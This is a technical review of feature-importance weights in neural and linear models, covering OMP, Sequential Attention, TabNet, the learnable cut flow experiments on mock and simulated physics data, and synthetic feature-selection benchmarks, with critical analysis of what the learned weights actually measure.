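Suppose the penalty $\lambda$ starts so high that all the unselected coefficients are zero, and then falls slowly. A coefficient stays at zero as long as the slope of the loss with respect to it is smaller than $\lambda$. In linear regression, this slope is proportional to the covariance between the feature and the residual, the part of the outcome that the selected features fail to predict. So if all features are on the same scale, the first to enter is the one whose covariance with the residual is largest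 in absolute value. An older algorithm, Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (OMP), selects that feature, refits the model and repeats. The two methods select the same features, except possibly when there are ties.

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, compare OMP with two other selection rules. The "Oblivious" rule takes the features with the highest individual correlations with the outcome, as one would with parallel scores. Forward Regression takes the feature that most increases $R^2$, the proportion of the outcome's variance that the model explains. Their proof contains an identity that shows how OMP differs from Forward Regression. If the outcome and the features all have a variance of 1,

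$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{residual},\,x)^2=(\text{gain in }R^2)\times(\text{share of the variance of }x\text{ that the selected features leave unexplained}).$$

OMP therefore measures conditional separating power with a discount for features that resemble the ones already selected. Suppose one candidate would raise $R^2$ by 0.10, but the selected features explain 80% of its variance. Another would raise $R^2$ by 0.05, and the selected features explain 10% of its variance. Their OMP scores are 0.020 and 0.045, so OMP chooses the second candidate, while Forward Regression chooses the first.

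In the two-feature example, the squared correlations with the class label are 0.5 and 0.2, so OMP selects feature 1. The residual then has no covariance with feature 2, whose score drops to zero. OMP also finds suppressors, but only after it has selected a feature that they can help. In the earlier five-sensor example, four sensors share a disturbance and the fifth records only that disturbance. OMP selects one of the four first, then the fifth.

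Das and Kempe also prove a lower bound on the $R^2$ of the set that OMP selects. Let $\lambda_{\min}$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of any $2k$ features, which is 1 if all the features are uncorrelated and close to 0 if some are nearly redundant. The $k$ features that OMP selects reach at least a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda_{\min}^2}$ of the $R^2$ of the best possible set of $k$. With uncorrelated features this fraction is 63%. A single pair with a correlation of 0.9 lowers $\lambda_{\min}$ to 0.1 or less, and the guaranteed fraction to at most 1%. Greedy methods usually do far better, and Das and Kempe give a sharper bound that partly explains why. But the guarantee is weak when features are redundant, and it applies to the selected set rather than to the scores.

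*Performance of ℓ1 Regularization for Sparse Convex Optimization* (Axiotis and Yasuda, 2023) extends the result from squared error to any strictly convex loss. The selected feature is then the one for which the loss has the steepest slope. *SequentialAttention++ for Block Sparsification* (Yasuda, Axiotis and colleagues, 2024) shows that gate weights of the form $e^{\alpha_j}$, a softmax without the division by the total, also act as a penalty that favours sparse solutions. Neither result covers an ordinary softmax gate on a deep network, whose loss is not convex. Fu and Axiotis still list guarantees for real deep learning as future work.

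The proof relies on a penalty strong enough to let in only one new feature at a time. The practical algorithm doesn't require such a penalty, so its first round is a joint fit with a softmax gate. This difference could affect which features are selected. In the five-sensor example, the suppressor has the largest standardised coefficient in a joint fit, so it could be selected in the first round, where OMP would give it a score of zero.

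### How well Sequential Attention selects features

Yasuda and colleagues tested the method on six data sets. They selected 50 features and measured the accuracy of a network with one hidden layer of 67 units. They compared it with the group lasso and with a version of OMP for neural networks, which scores inputs by the gradients of the loss while treating the hidden layer as fixed. In a separate test, they selected 64 features either one per round or all in a single round, keeping the total amount of training the same.

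| Data set | Sequential Attention, 50 features | Group lasso, 50 features | OMP, 50 features | One per round, 64 features | All at once, 64 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse proteins | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.956 | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.963 | 0.932 |
| Clothing images | 0.854 | 0.834 | 0.829 | 0.860 | 0.843 |
| Spoken letters | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.727 | 0.934 | 0.782 |
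| Object images | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| Smartphone motion | 0.931 | 0.933 | 0.905 | 0.938 | 0.913 |

The last two columns are the most relevant to importance weights, because selecting all 64 features at once amounts to training a joint softmax gate and ranking the features by its weights. This lowered accuracy on spoken letters by 15 percentage points. On the handwritten digits, the selected pixels clumped together as more were selected per round, and neighbouring pixels tend to carry the same information. The mouse proteins showed no such loss of accuracy, perhaps because those features are less redundant.

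OMP did much worse than Sequential Attention on several data sets, especially spoken letters. The theorem shows that the two methods are equivalent in the linear case, so these results are direct evidence that the equivalence does not carry over to neural networks, at least for this version of OMP.

The larger test predicted clicks on Criteo, a data set of more than three billion online advertising records with 39 features. The table shows the AUC for Sequential Attention and for the group lasso with the better of two penalty strengths.

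| Features selected | Sequential Attention | Group lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.683 |
| 10 | 0.702 | 0.719 |
| 15 | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| 20 | 0.730 | 0.726 |
| 25 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| 30 | 0.734 | 0.734 |
| 35 | 0.735 | 0.735 |

Sequential Attention did worse with 5 or 10 features, slightly better with 15 or 20, and about equally well with more. Yasuda and colleagues conclude that it is particularly good at finding valuable features once the model already has a few. The weak start matters more than the later improvement for someone who reads the order of selection as a ranking, because people pay most attention to the first few places.

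Yasuda and colleagues also tested whether the weights reflect conditional gains. On the handwritten digits, they fixed the first 0, 9 or 49 selected pixels and trained a separate model for each remaining pixel to measure how much it added. The 50 pixels with the largest gains and the 50 with the largest weights formed similar patterns. The rank correlation between gains and weights fell as the number of selected pixels grew, which they expected because the remaining pixels then differ less in what they add. The test supports reading the weights as conditional gains early in the selection, but it covers only one data set.

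### TabNet

*TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) is a classifier for tabular data that also processes features in steps, but it trains all the steps together. Each step has a mask, a set of importance weights that sum to 1 and can differ from case to case. The step multiplies the features by its mask, and a small network uses the result to produce a contribution to the prediction and information for choosing the next mask. A final layer converts the sum of the contributions into the prediction.

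The mask at step $i$ is

$$M_i=\mathrm{sparsemax}(P_{i-1}\,h_i),\qquad P_i=\prod_{m=1}^{i}(\gamma-M_m),$$

where $h_i$ contains the scores that the network computes for the features, and sparsemax is the same function that Dong and Arık use. The multiplier $P$ starts at 1 for every feature and keeps a record of past use. With $\gamma=1$, a feature that had a weight of 1 in an earlier step gets a multiplier of zero, so Arık and Pfister describe this setting as allowing each feature to be used in only one step. Larger values of $\gamma$ make reuse easier.

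The multiplier can shift weight from one correlated feature to another. Suppose two near-copies have scores of 2 and 1.5 in both of the first two steps, and $\gamma=1.5$.

| | Weight in step 1 | Multiplier after step 1 | Score in step 2 | Weight in step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| Second copy | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.875 | 0.69 |

If both steps contribute equally to the prediction, the average weights are 0.53 and 0.47. OMP would select one copy and give the other a score near zero, because it scores features by how well they explain the residual. TabNet's multiplier depends only on how much the network has used each feature, so it favors an unused copy even if that copy adds no information. The network can learn scores that counteract this, or make the second step contribute little, so the final split depends on training.

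A second term in TabNet's loss penalises the entropy of each mask, which is high when the weight is spread over many features. Within a step, this favours putting all the weight on one copy of a duplicated feature. Together, the two terms encourage TabNet to use one copy in one step and the other in a later step.

Arık and Pfister get one score per feature by averaging TabNet's masks over the steps, giving more weight to steps with larger positive outputs. In a test on whether mushrooms are edible, odour received 43% of the total weight. A model that uses only odour is right more than 98.5% of the time, and TabNet reached 100%. Once odour is included, all the other features together can add less than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, yet they received 57% of the weight. The combined mask is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy each feature adds.

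Changing $\gamma$ had little effect on TabNet's accuracy in a test that predicted forest type from maps. Accuracy was 96.7% with $\gamma=1$, 97.0% with $\gamma=1.5$ and 96.5% with $\gamma=3$. It is therefore little help in choosing $\gamma$, which can move weight between similar features.

TabNet can still use the same feature in several steps, which *InterpreTabNet* (2024) gives as one reason TabNet's masks are hard to read. InterpreTabNet adds a term to the training objective that rewards differences between successive masks. The resulting masks overlap less partly because of this term, so separate masks are not evidence that the features contain separate information.

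## The Learnable Cut Flow experiments

Li and Sun's physics classifier allows an unusually direct test of learned importance weights, because most of its test data follow known formulas. *Learnable cut flow for high energy physics* automates the cut flow, a traditional method in which physicists take one measured quantity at a time, choose a boundary, or cut, and discard the collisions on the wrong side. A collision counts as signal if it passes every cut. The method is easy to follow, but physicists must choose the quantities, their order and the boundaries by hand. Li and Sun instead train the boundaries by gradient descent, together with a softmax importance weight for each quantity.

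### A cut as a single neuron

A hard cut outputs 1 on one side of the boundary and 0 on the other. Gradient descent can't train it, because moving the boundary slightly leaves almost every output unchanged. Li and Sun replace the step with a sigmoid, which turns the cut into a neuron with one input:

$$\hat y_{ij}=\sigma(s_jw_jx_{ij}-c_j).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $x_{ij}$ is the standardised value of feature $j$ for collision $i$, $s_j$ is the importance weight, and $w_j$ and $c_j$ are ordinary trainable numbers. A collision passes if the output is above 0.5, so the boundary is at $c_j/(s_jw_j)$, and the sign of $w_j$ determines which side passes. As with other gates, halving $s_j$ and doubling $w_j$ leaves the output unchanged.

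A feature such as $x_3$ needs two boundaries because its signal lies in the middle of its range, with background on both sides. Each feature therefore has two neurons, one trained on the values below a chosen centre and the other on the values above it. Fixed rules combine the two boundaries into a single cut, which can accept the middle, the edges or one side. Li and Sun set the centres by hand after looking at the distributions, so the classifier's ability to use $x_3$ depends partly on human judgement.

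### Parallel and sequential training

Both versions of the classifier minimise a sum of separate losses:

$$L=\frac1N\sum_i\sum_j m_{ij}L_{ij},$$

where $L_{ij}$ is the cross-entropy loss of feature $j$'s prediction for collision $i$. In the parallel version, $m_{ij}$ is always 1, so every cut trains on all the collisions. In the sequential version, $m_{ij}$ is 0 for collisions that the earlier cuts have rejected, so each cut trains only on the remaining ones.

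In the parallel version, only the softmax connects the features during training. None of the loss terms depends on how well the cuts work together, yet the finished classifier accepts a collision only if it passes all of them. Hance and Robles (2025), in *Learning selection cuts with gradients*, avoid this mismatch. They also use one neuron per cut, but multiply the neurons' outputs into one score and train that score with a single loss. They usually fix each network weight at 1 or −1 and use no importance weights, so training adjusts only the position of each cut. Aly and Gerlach (2025), in *Differentiating a HEP Analysis Pipeline within the Scikit-HEP Software Ecosystem*, tune smoothed cuts directly for the statistical significance of a search for a hypothetical particle.

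### What moves the importance weights

Let $\alpha_k$ be the score that the softmax turns into the importance weight $s_k$. For one neuron per feature in the parallel version, Li and Sun derive the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha_k}=s_k\Bigl(\delta_k-\sum_j s_j\delta_j\Bigr),\qquad
\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_i(\hat y_{ij}-y_i)\,w_jx_{ij},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for signal and 0 for background. A feature gains weight if its $\delta$ is below the weighted average and loses weight if it is above. Li and Sun interpret $\delta_k$ as the mismatch between a feature's predictions and the labels, so that training should move weight towards reliable features.

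Early in training, while the coefficients $s_jw_j$ are close to zero, every prediction is near 0.5, and $\delta_j$ is about $-w_j/4$ times the gap between the class means in standardised units. That gap is 0.89 for $x_5$, 1.41 for $x_1$ and 1.66 for $x_6$. If the three network weights start equal and with the right sign, the stronger features have lower values of $\delta$ and gain weight first.

Later the connection disappears. The gradient for the network weight is

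$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=\frac{s_j}{N}\sum_i(\hat y_{ij}-y_i)\,x_{ij},
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\delta_j=\frac{w_j}{s_j}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}.$$

Once $w_j$ reaches its best value, its gradient and $\delta_j$ are both zero, whether the feature is strong or weak. A cut on a weak feature still misclassifies many collisions, but the errors no longer vary with $x_j$ in a way that a different coefficient could correct. When all the cuts have reached their best coefficients, every $\delta$ is zero and the importance weights stop changing, whatever their values. The same is true with two neurons per feature, and in the sequential version once the set of remaining collisions has settled.

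The loss therefore has no preferred set of importance weights, and the final ones depend on the path that training took.

### The artificial features

Li and Sun generate ten features and combine them into six data sets, Mock1 to Mock6. Each set contains 100,000 signal and 100,000 background events, half for training and half for testing. They write the distributions as N(mean, 4), where 4 is the variance. The sequential classifier's 84.0% accuracy on a set where $x_1$ was the only informative feature confirms this, because the best cut on $x_1$ should be right 84.1% of the time if the standard deviation is 2, but only 69% if it is 4.

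The table gives the separating power of each feature, calculated from these formulas. For $x_3$ and $x_4$, the AUC uses the distance from zero.

| Feature | Signal mean | Background mean | AUC | Best accuracy alone | Best slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | −2 | 2 | 0.921 | 84.1% | 2.83 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | −2 | 0.921 | 84.1% | 2.83 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | −5 or 5 | 0.926 | 85.4% | 4.9 |
| $x_4$ | −5 or 5 | 0 | 0.926 | 85.4% | 4.9 |
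| $x_5$ | −1 | 1 | 0.760 | 69.1% | 1.12 |
| $x_6$ | −3 | 3 | 0.983 | 93.3% | 5.41 |
| $x_7$, $x_8$ | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| $x_9 = 0.9x_1$ + noise | −1.8 | 1.8 | 0.892 | 80.9% | 2.32 |
| $x_{10} = 0.7x_1$ + noise | −1.4 | 1.4 | 0.875 | 79.2% | 2.10 |

The last column gives the size of the coefficient $s_jw_j$ that best fits the standardised feature. For $x_3$ and $x_4$, it gives the approximate value for each of the two neurons. Within each class, the features are independent, except for $x_1$ and its noisy copies, $x_9$ and $x_{10}$.

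Li and Sun trained each classifier ten times with the Adam optimiser and report these averages. The third column gives the accuracy of the best cut on the best single feature, calculated from the formulas.

| Data set | Features, in order | Best single feature | Parallel accuracy | Sequential accuracy | Parallel significance | Sequential significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock1 | $x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4$ | 85.4% | 75.8% | 88.3% | 34.3 | 7.8 |
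| Mock2 | $x_1,x_5,x_6$ | 93.3% | 77.1% | 89.4% | 17.0 | 8.8 |
| Mock3 | $x_1,x_7,x_8$ | 84.1% | 81.4% | 84.0% | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Mock4 | $x_1,x_9,x_{10}$ | 84.1% | 80.4% | 84.0% | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Mock5 | $x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4,x_5,x_7,x_9$ | 85.4% | 66.7% | 88.3% | 52.1 | 7.8 |
| Mock6 | $x_1,x_2,x_7,x_3,x_5,x_4,x_9$ | 85.4% | 66.1% | 88.4% | 50.8 | 7.9 |

Significance is the expected number of signal events that pass, divided by the square root of the expected number of background events that pass. For the mock data, Li and Sun assume that background is a million times more common than signal. Strict cuts can therefore raise the significance even when they discard much of the signal.

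The parallel classifier was less accurate than the best single feature on every set, though its cuts were not badly placed. With each Mock1 cut at its own best position, about 25,800 of the 50,000 signal events in the test set should pass all four cuts, and 25,734 did. Each cut discards around 15% of the signal, and these losses accumulate because an event must pass every cut.

### Equal features with unequal weights

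In Mock1, the four features are almost equally good at separating the classes, but their importance weights differ widely.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy alone | 84.1% | 84.1% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Parallel weight | 0.184 | 0.181 | 0.317 | 0.318 |
| Share of the total best slope | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| Sequential weight | 0.220 | 0.169 | 0.347 | 0.264 |

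In the parallel version, the features with two boundaries got about 1.7 times the weight of the others. This may be because the weights follow each feature's best slope (third row). Dividing that slope by the sum of all four reproduces the learned weights to within 0.002.

The slopes are larger for $x_3$ and $x_4$ for two reasons. On each side of the centre, the signal and background means are 5 apart, compared with 4 for $x_1$, so the log-odds change about 1.2 times as fast. The overall standard deviation is also larger, 4.06 instead of 2.83, and standardising multiplies the slope by it. The steeper slope hardly improves accuracy, because signal and background overlap on both sides instead of one. A feature with one boundary and normal distributions would need about 92% accuracy to have the same slope as $x_3$.

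Since $s_jw_j$ equals the best slope, importance weights proportional to the slopes imply that the network weights all ended up about the same size. Adam could produce this result because it tends to move different parameters at similar speeds. The importance weights sum to 1 and the best slopes sum to about 15.5, so the network weights have to grow to around 15 before all the cuts can fit. With Adam they would grow together, and the importance weights would account for the differences between the slopes. This explanation is an inference from the reported weights, and another optimiser could reach the same cuts with different weights.

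It also predicts when the ranking should be right. For a normally distributed feature with equal spread in both classes, the best slope after standardising is

$$d'\sqrt{1+\frac{d'^2}{4}},$$

which always rises with d-prime. Features of this kind should therefore appear in the correct order in the parallel version, whatever their units.

Mock2 contains only such features, and the parallel weights put them in the right order: $x_5$, then $x_1$, then $x_6$. Weights proportional to the slopes would be 0.12, 0.30 and 0.58. Li and Sun conclude that the mechanism captures each feature's "discriminative power". The experiment supports this for independent features with the same shape and within-class spread, but Mock1 shows that the conclusion fails when the shapes differ.

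### The effect of coming first

In Mock1, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are mirror images, but their sequential weights differ: $x_1$, which came first, received 0.220 and $x_2$ received 0.169. Ideal sequential scores would be equal, because the two features are independent within each class. Rejecting events by their value of $x_1$ changes the fraction of the remaining data that is signal, but not the distribution of $x_2$ within either class, so the best slope for $x_2$ is still 2.83 and only its boundary moves. The difference between the weights therefore comes from the order and the training path.

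In Mock2, too, the sequential version gave $x_1$ much more weight than the parallel version did. Li and Sun describe the ranking as largely unchanged, but their sequential classifier was right 89.4% of the time, while a single cut on $x_6$ would be right 93.3% of the time. The sequential classifier does worse because the early cut on $x_1$, placed at its own best position, discards 16% of the signal, and no later cut can recover those events. Putting the best feature first would avoid this, but the method does not learn the order. Li and Sun mention learning it as a possible extension.

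Sequential training also makes later cuts looser. After the cut on $x_1$, signal outnumbers background by about 5 to 1, so the next cut should reject an event only if its value is much more typical of background. In Mock1, the best boundary for $x_2$ moves from 0 to −1.67, where it accepts 97% of the remaining signal and 43% of the remaining background. As a result, the sequential version keeps far more signal than the parallel version, but also more background (1,577 events in Mock1, compared with 34).

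### Irrelevant and redundant features

Mock3 combines $x_1$ with the two irrelevant features. Both versions gave $x_7$ and $x_8$ weights close to zero, which is correct under every statistical notion of importance. The gradient can produce this result even though nothing in the loss penalises useless features. The best coefficient for $x_7$ is zero, so its $\delta$ approaches zero. While the coefficient of $x_1$ is still too small, the $\delta$ of $x_1$ is negative and makes the weighted average negative. The $\delta$ of $x_7$ is then above average, so $x_7$ loses weight. This stops when $x_1$ is fully fitted, which can leave $x_7$ with a small positive weight.

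That small weight lowered accuracy in the parallel version. The classifier ignores features whose weights are below 5% of the average weight, a threshold of 0.0167 for three features. In two of the ten runs, $x_7$ received weights of 0.0183 and 0.0187, so the classifier applied a cut to it at an almost random position. The average accuracy over the ten runs fell to 81.4%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. If the other eight runs matched the sequential version's 84.0%, the two affected runs averaged about 71%.

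In Mock5, which has more informative features, the weight of $x_7$ fell to zero. Li and Sun attribute this to a lower weighted average of $\delta$. The slopes are consistent with this explanation. They sum to about 19 in Mock5 but only 2.83 in Mock3, so the network weights have further to grow and the pressure on $x_7$ lasts longer. The weight of an irrelevant feature can therefore depend on how much the network has to learn from the other features.

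Mock4 tests actual redundancy by combining $x_1$ with its noisy copies $x_9$ and $x_{10}$. In the parallel version, the copies kept substantial weights, in line with how well each separates the classes alone, which is the right result for a measure of marginal separating power. Li and Sun describe the method as robust to high correlation, but the parallel weights don't show that the copies are redundant. The extra cuts also lowered accuracy from 84.1% with $x_1$ alone to 80.4%.

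The parallel version reached a higher significance than the sequential version (4.0 compared with 3.6) because its selection was stricter, not because the copies were useful. Its three cuts together accept 70% of the signal and 9.4% of the background. A cut on $x_1$ alone that accepted 70% of the signal would let through only 7.0% of the background, for a significance of about 4.6. Similarly, in Mock2, a cut on $x_6$ alone that accepted as much signal as the three parallel cuts would have a significance of about 21.5, compared with 17.0 for the three cuts.

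In the sequential version, $x_9$ and $x_{10}$ received reduced but nonzero weights, even though their cuts accepted almost every remaining event. Li and Sun explain that the copies produce a moderate loss, unlike the irrelevant features. A more specific reason is that the cut on $x_1$ records only that $x_1$ was below the boundary, which is much less information than its value. Among the events that pass, signal still tends to have lower values of $x_1$ than background, and $x_9$ partly recovers this difference, with an AUC of about 0.73 among those events. So even with perfect training, this kind of sequential architecture does not measure what a feature adds to the full values of the earlier features, because it discards most of the information in those values.

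### Changing the order

Mock5 and Mock6 contain the same seven features in different orders. Reordering barely changed the weights in the parallel version, as expected. In the sequential version, $x_5$ had a weight of zero in Mock5, where it came after $x_4$, but a positive weight in Mock6, where it came before $x_4$. The accuracy was almost the same, 88.3% and 88.4%, even though the weight of $x_5$ depended on the order.

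In Mock5, $x_5$ is independent of the other features within each class, so it adds information to any combination of them. For example, the best linear classifier on $x_1$ and $x_2$ is right 92.1% of the time, and adding $x_5$ raises this to 93.3%. Li and Sun say that $x_5$ provides no information for the final classification, which is true of the trained cuts but not of the data. A weight of zero for $x_5$ is therefore wrong as a measure of either marginal or conditional separating power.

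Li and Sun attribute the change to the order and to the loss that $x_5$ generates. Their formula for the sequential mask suggests another cause. The mask keeps an event only if it passes both neurons of the previous cut. This works for $x_3$, where the signal lies between the two boundaries. For $x_4$, however, one neuron accepts values below the lower boundary and the other values above the upper one, so no value can pass both.

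If the program follows this formula and carries each rejection forward, no event reaches the features after $x_4$. Their loss and $\delta$ are then zero, so they lose weight while the earlier features are still being fitted. This matches the results in Mock5, where all three features after $x_4$ ($x_5$, $x_7$ and $x_9$) had zero weights. It also matches Mock6, where $x_5$ came before $x_4$ and kept some weight, while the cut on $x_9$, the only feature after $x_4$, again accepted its full range. Mock1 would be unaffected because $x_4$ came last. The zero weights in Mock5 may therefore result from the order of the features rather than their separating power. Running the program with $x_4$ in different positions would show whether the order is the cause.

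The parallel results on these two sets also depend on few events, since only 6 of the 50,000 background events in the test set passed all the cuts. In another test set of the same size, chance alone would change that count by about 2 or 3 and the significance by about 20%. The reported variation between training runs, 1.1 for a significance of 52.1, does not include this uncertainty.

### Simulated particle collisions

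The last test uses the simulated W boson collisions. Besides the jet mass, $M_{\text{jet}}$, the classifier receives five quantities describing how the jet's energy is distributed. One of them, $\tau_{21}$, helps distinguish jets with two cores, which are typical of the signal, from jets with one. Li and Sun removed extreme values before training. They compared both versions with boosted decision trees and with an ordinary neural network with five hidden layers.

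The paper's counts and accuracies imply a test set of about 44,500 signal and 31,200 background events. The second and third columns are calculated from these totals.

| Classifier | Signal accepted | Background accepted | Accuracy | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 93% | 20% | 87.5% | 6.48 |
| Neural network | 92% | 18% | 87.9% | 6.81 |
| Parallel cuts | 55% | 9% | 69.7% | 5.65 |
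| Sequential cuts | 91% | 21% | 86.0% | 6.14 |

The sequential cuts came within two percentage points of the neural network's accuracy. The parallel cuts rejected almost half of the signal, and this time their strictness did not lead to higher significance.

No formula gives the true separating power of these inputs, so one can only check whether the weights look plausible. In the parallel version, an energy ratio called $D_2^{\beta=2}$ ranked second, ahead of the related $D_2^{\beta=1}$. Li and Sun point out that signal and background overlap less on $D_2^{\beta=2}$ than on $D_2^{\beta=1}$. This is consistent with the parallel weights reflecting marginal separating power, though one pair of inputs is weak evidence.

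The sequential weights are harder to interpret. The cuts on $M_{\text{jet}}$ and another energy ratio, $C_2^{\beta=1}$, came first and removed most of the background. The later cut on $\tau_{21}$ accepted its full range, so removing that cut would not change how the classifier sorts any collision. Yet $\tau_{21}$ had about the same weight as $C_2^{\beta=2}$, and no input had a weight close to zero. Li and Sun suggest that $\tau_{21}$ kept its weight because it separates the classes moderately well and is not highly correlated with the other inputs. Those properties could make it useful in another classifier, but its weight in this one does not reflect any effect on the decisions.

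Li and Sun suggest that the weights can guide the choice of inputs in real analyses. One could test this by dropping the low-weight inputs and checking whether the significance of the parallel cuts rises, but a rise alone would not show that these were the right inputs to drop.

A classifier that requires events to pass every cut can benefit from pruning even when the discarded features are informative. Suppose each cut accepts 90% of the signal, independently of the others. Six cuts together accept 53% of the signal, while three accept 73%. Dropping three cuts also lets in more background, but the extra signal can outweigh it if the remaining cuts already remove most of the background. Attributing the benefit to the importance weights would require comparing the features selected by weight with other sets of the same size, such as random sets or the features with the highest individual AUCs.

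## Synthetic benchmarks with known answers

Li and Sun could check their mock weights against the truth because they had chosen the distributions themselves. Other researchers build larger artificial data sets to allow the same kind of check. Each data set comes with a list of the features that ought to score highly, but the lists are based on different notions of importance. A method can therefore pass one benchmark and fail another even though it measures the same thing in both.

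### Building the data

The usual recipe starts with a few informative features and adds others with a chosen relationship to them.

| Feature | Marginal power | Conditional power | In the formula for the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative and independent | yes | yes | yes |
| Irrelevant | no | no | no |
| Noisy copy of an informative feature | yes | no | no |
| Exact copy | yes | no, and the original loses its own | no |
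| Exact sum of informative features | usually | no, and its parts lose theirs | no |
| One of two features whose product sets the class | no | yes | yes |
| Suppressor | no | yes | depends on the design |

It is easy to overlook that including a sum makes each of its parts redundant. If the data contain $X_1$, $X_2$ and $S=X_1+X_2$, then $X_1=S-X_2$, so $X_1$ adds nothing to the other two. The product row assumes independent features that are symmetric around zero. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) uses a data set of this kind, called Pairs, in which six of the 12 features matter but none has any marginal power. Whether the answer key includes a suppressor depends on how the designer generates the data. If the designer calculates the class from the features, the suppressor appears in the formula, so the key includes it. If the designer draws the features from the class,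 as Li and Sun did, the key normally lists the features that contain signal, which excludes the suppressor.

The designer then varies one thing at a time, such as the number of irrelevant features, the correlation between features or the number of cases, and generates several data sets at each setting. When the correlation varies, each feature's own distribution should stay fixed, so that any change in the weights comes from the correlation.

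Zhao, Anand and Wang (2019), in *Maximum Relevance and Minimum Redundancy Feature Selection Methods*, generated data with 70 features: 10 informative, 20 linear combinations of random subsets of those 10, 20 non-linear functions of such combinations, and 20 irrelevant. Each informative feature almost certainly appears in at least one exact linear combination, so strictly speaking none of the 70 has any conditional power. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by judging each ranking by the AUC of classifiers trained on its top features. The top features by random forest importance were highly correlated with one another, and a forest trained on the top five reached an AUC of 0.740. Dividing each feature's importance score by its average overlap with the features already chosen raised the AUC to 0.751. With 15 features, both rankings reached 0.757.

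Another common method places clusters of cases at the corners of a hypercube, gives each class the same number of clusters, and labels the cube's coordinates as the informative features. *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (2026) tests learned weights on a data set built this way. The method can label a feature informative when it carries no information about the class. This is clearest with two coordinates and four corners, which can be divided equally between two classes in three ways. In one, the XOR pattern, the class depends on whether the two coordinates match. In the other two, a single coordinate decides the class, and the other carries no information if the clusters all have the same shape.

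### Scoring

Most benchmarks score a method on whether it finds the relevant features. The true positive rate is the share of relevant features that the method selects, and the false discovery rate is the share of selected features that are irrelevant. If the method must select exactly as many features as are relevant, each relevant feature it misses is replaced by an irrelevant one, so the two rates add up to 100%.

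Rank correlation with the true separating power also tests the order, but irrelevant features can inflate it. Suppose three features have d-primes of 3, 2 and 1, another 20 are irrelevant, and a method gives the irrelevant ones zero weight but puts the other three in reverse order. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.99 over all 23 features but −1 over the three relevant ones. Calculating the correlation over the relevant features only is therefore a better test of whether weights reflect separating power.

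### Logic circuits

Kamalov and colleagues built their data sets from electronics: three logic circuits, a 16-segment display that shows letters and digits, and a set of parallel resistors. Each has 100 features. They tested four standard selection methods on the circuit called ANDOR, where

$$Y=(X_1\wedge X_2)\vee(X_3\wedge X_4),$$

so the class is 1 if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 1 or $X_3$ and $X_4$ are. The data also contain the negation of each of these four features, two noisy copies of the class label and 90 random features.

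With 50 cases, the methods mostly separated relevant from irrelevant features, but the negations scored about as high as the originals. Kamalov and colleagues count this as a weakness of the methods. But the same circuit can be written using the negations, and no amount of data would show which version the designer had used. The answer key therefore lists the features that appear in the designer's formula, which can't be determined from the data.

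If the inputs are fair coin tosses, each relevant feature matches the class in 68.75% of cases and each noisy copy of the label matches it in 70%. A perfect measure of marginal power would therefore rank the two "undesirable" noisy copies above all four relevant features. A univariate test and the lasso scored both groups highly. Only a forest of randomised trees, which can combine features, scored the noisy copies clearly below the relevant features.

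Recursive elimination, which repeatedly refits a linear classifier and drops the feature with the smallest coefficient, did worst. Its rankings varied widely over ten versions of the data, and the only feature with a median rank in the top four was $X_8$, one of the negations. Kamalov and colleagues count $X_8$ as the one correct selection, which contradicts their own labels. The small samples explain part of the instability, because the best match among 90 random features would agree with the class by chance in about 34 of 50 cases, as often as a typical relevant feature does.

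### Non-linear signals among decoys

*A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of gates. Its data sets have 1,000 cases and a handful of relevant features, plus enough irrelevant "decoys" to bring the total to 2,048 features. In RING, the positive cases form a ring in the plane of two features, and each feature has some nonlinear separating power on its own. In XOR, the positive cases fill two opposite quadrants, so neither feature has any separating power on its own. RING+XOR combines the two patterns, and RING+XOR+SUM adds two features that matter through their noisy sum.

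The score is the share of relevant features among the top $p$, where $p$ is the number of relevant features, averaged over all data set sizes. The smallest data sets contain no decoys, so every method scores 100% on them. The first row of the table gives the expected average for a random ranking, calculated from the list of sizes.

| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
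| Random ranking | 18.2 | 18.2 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| Softmax gate | 26.5 | 31.8 | 24.6 | 40.3 |
| Sigmoid gate | 34.1 | 60.6 | 37.5 | 55.8 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| Mutual information | 92.6 | 18.2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| Random forest | 100 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 |

Mutual information nearly solves RING but does no better than guessing on XOR. The XOR result is expected, because mutual information measures each feature's separating power on its own, and the XOR features have none individually. LassoNet shows the opposite pattern, because a network can learn the interaction between the XOR features.

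Both gates are versions of CancelOut, and both did poorly. A method that was perfect with up to eight features and random beyond that would score 29.5% on RING, so the sigmoid gate's 34.1% means that it worked only when there were few decoys. The softmax gate did worse. With 2,048 features, it begins by shrinking every input to about 0.05% of its size, which makes learning difficult. Passemiers and colleagues found that rescaling the inputs after the gate helped this network fit its training data, but they left the rescaling out of the benchmark because it would have made the weights uninterpretable. The comparison between the gates is not quite fair, since only the sigmoid gate had a penalty on its weights. The original penalty pulls the scores towards zero, which gives a weight of 0.5, so Passemiers and colleagues penalised the sum of the weights instead.

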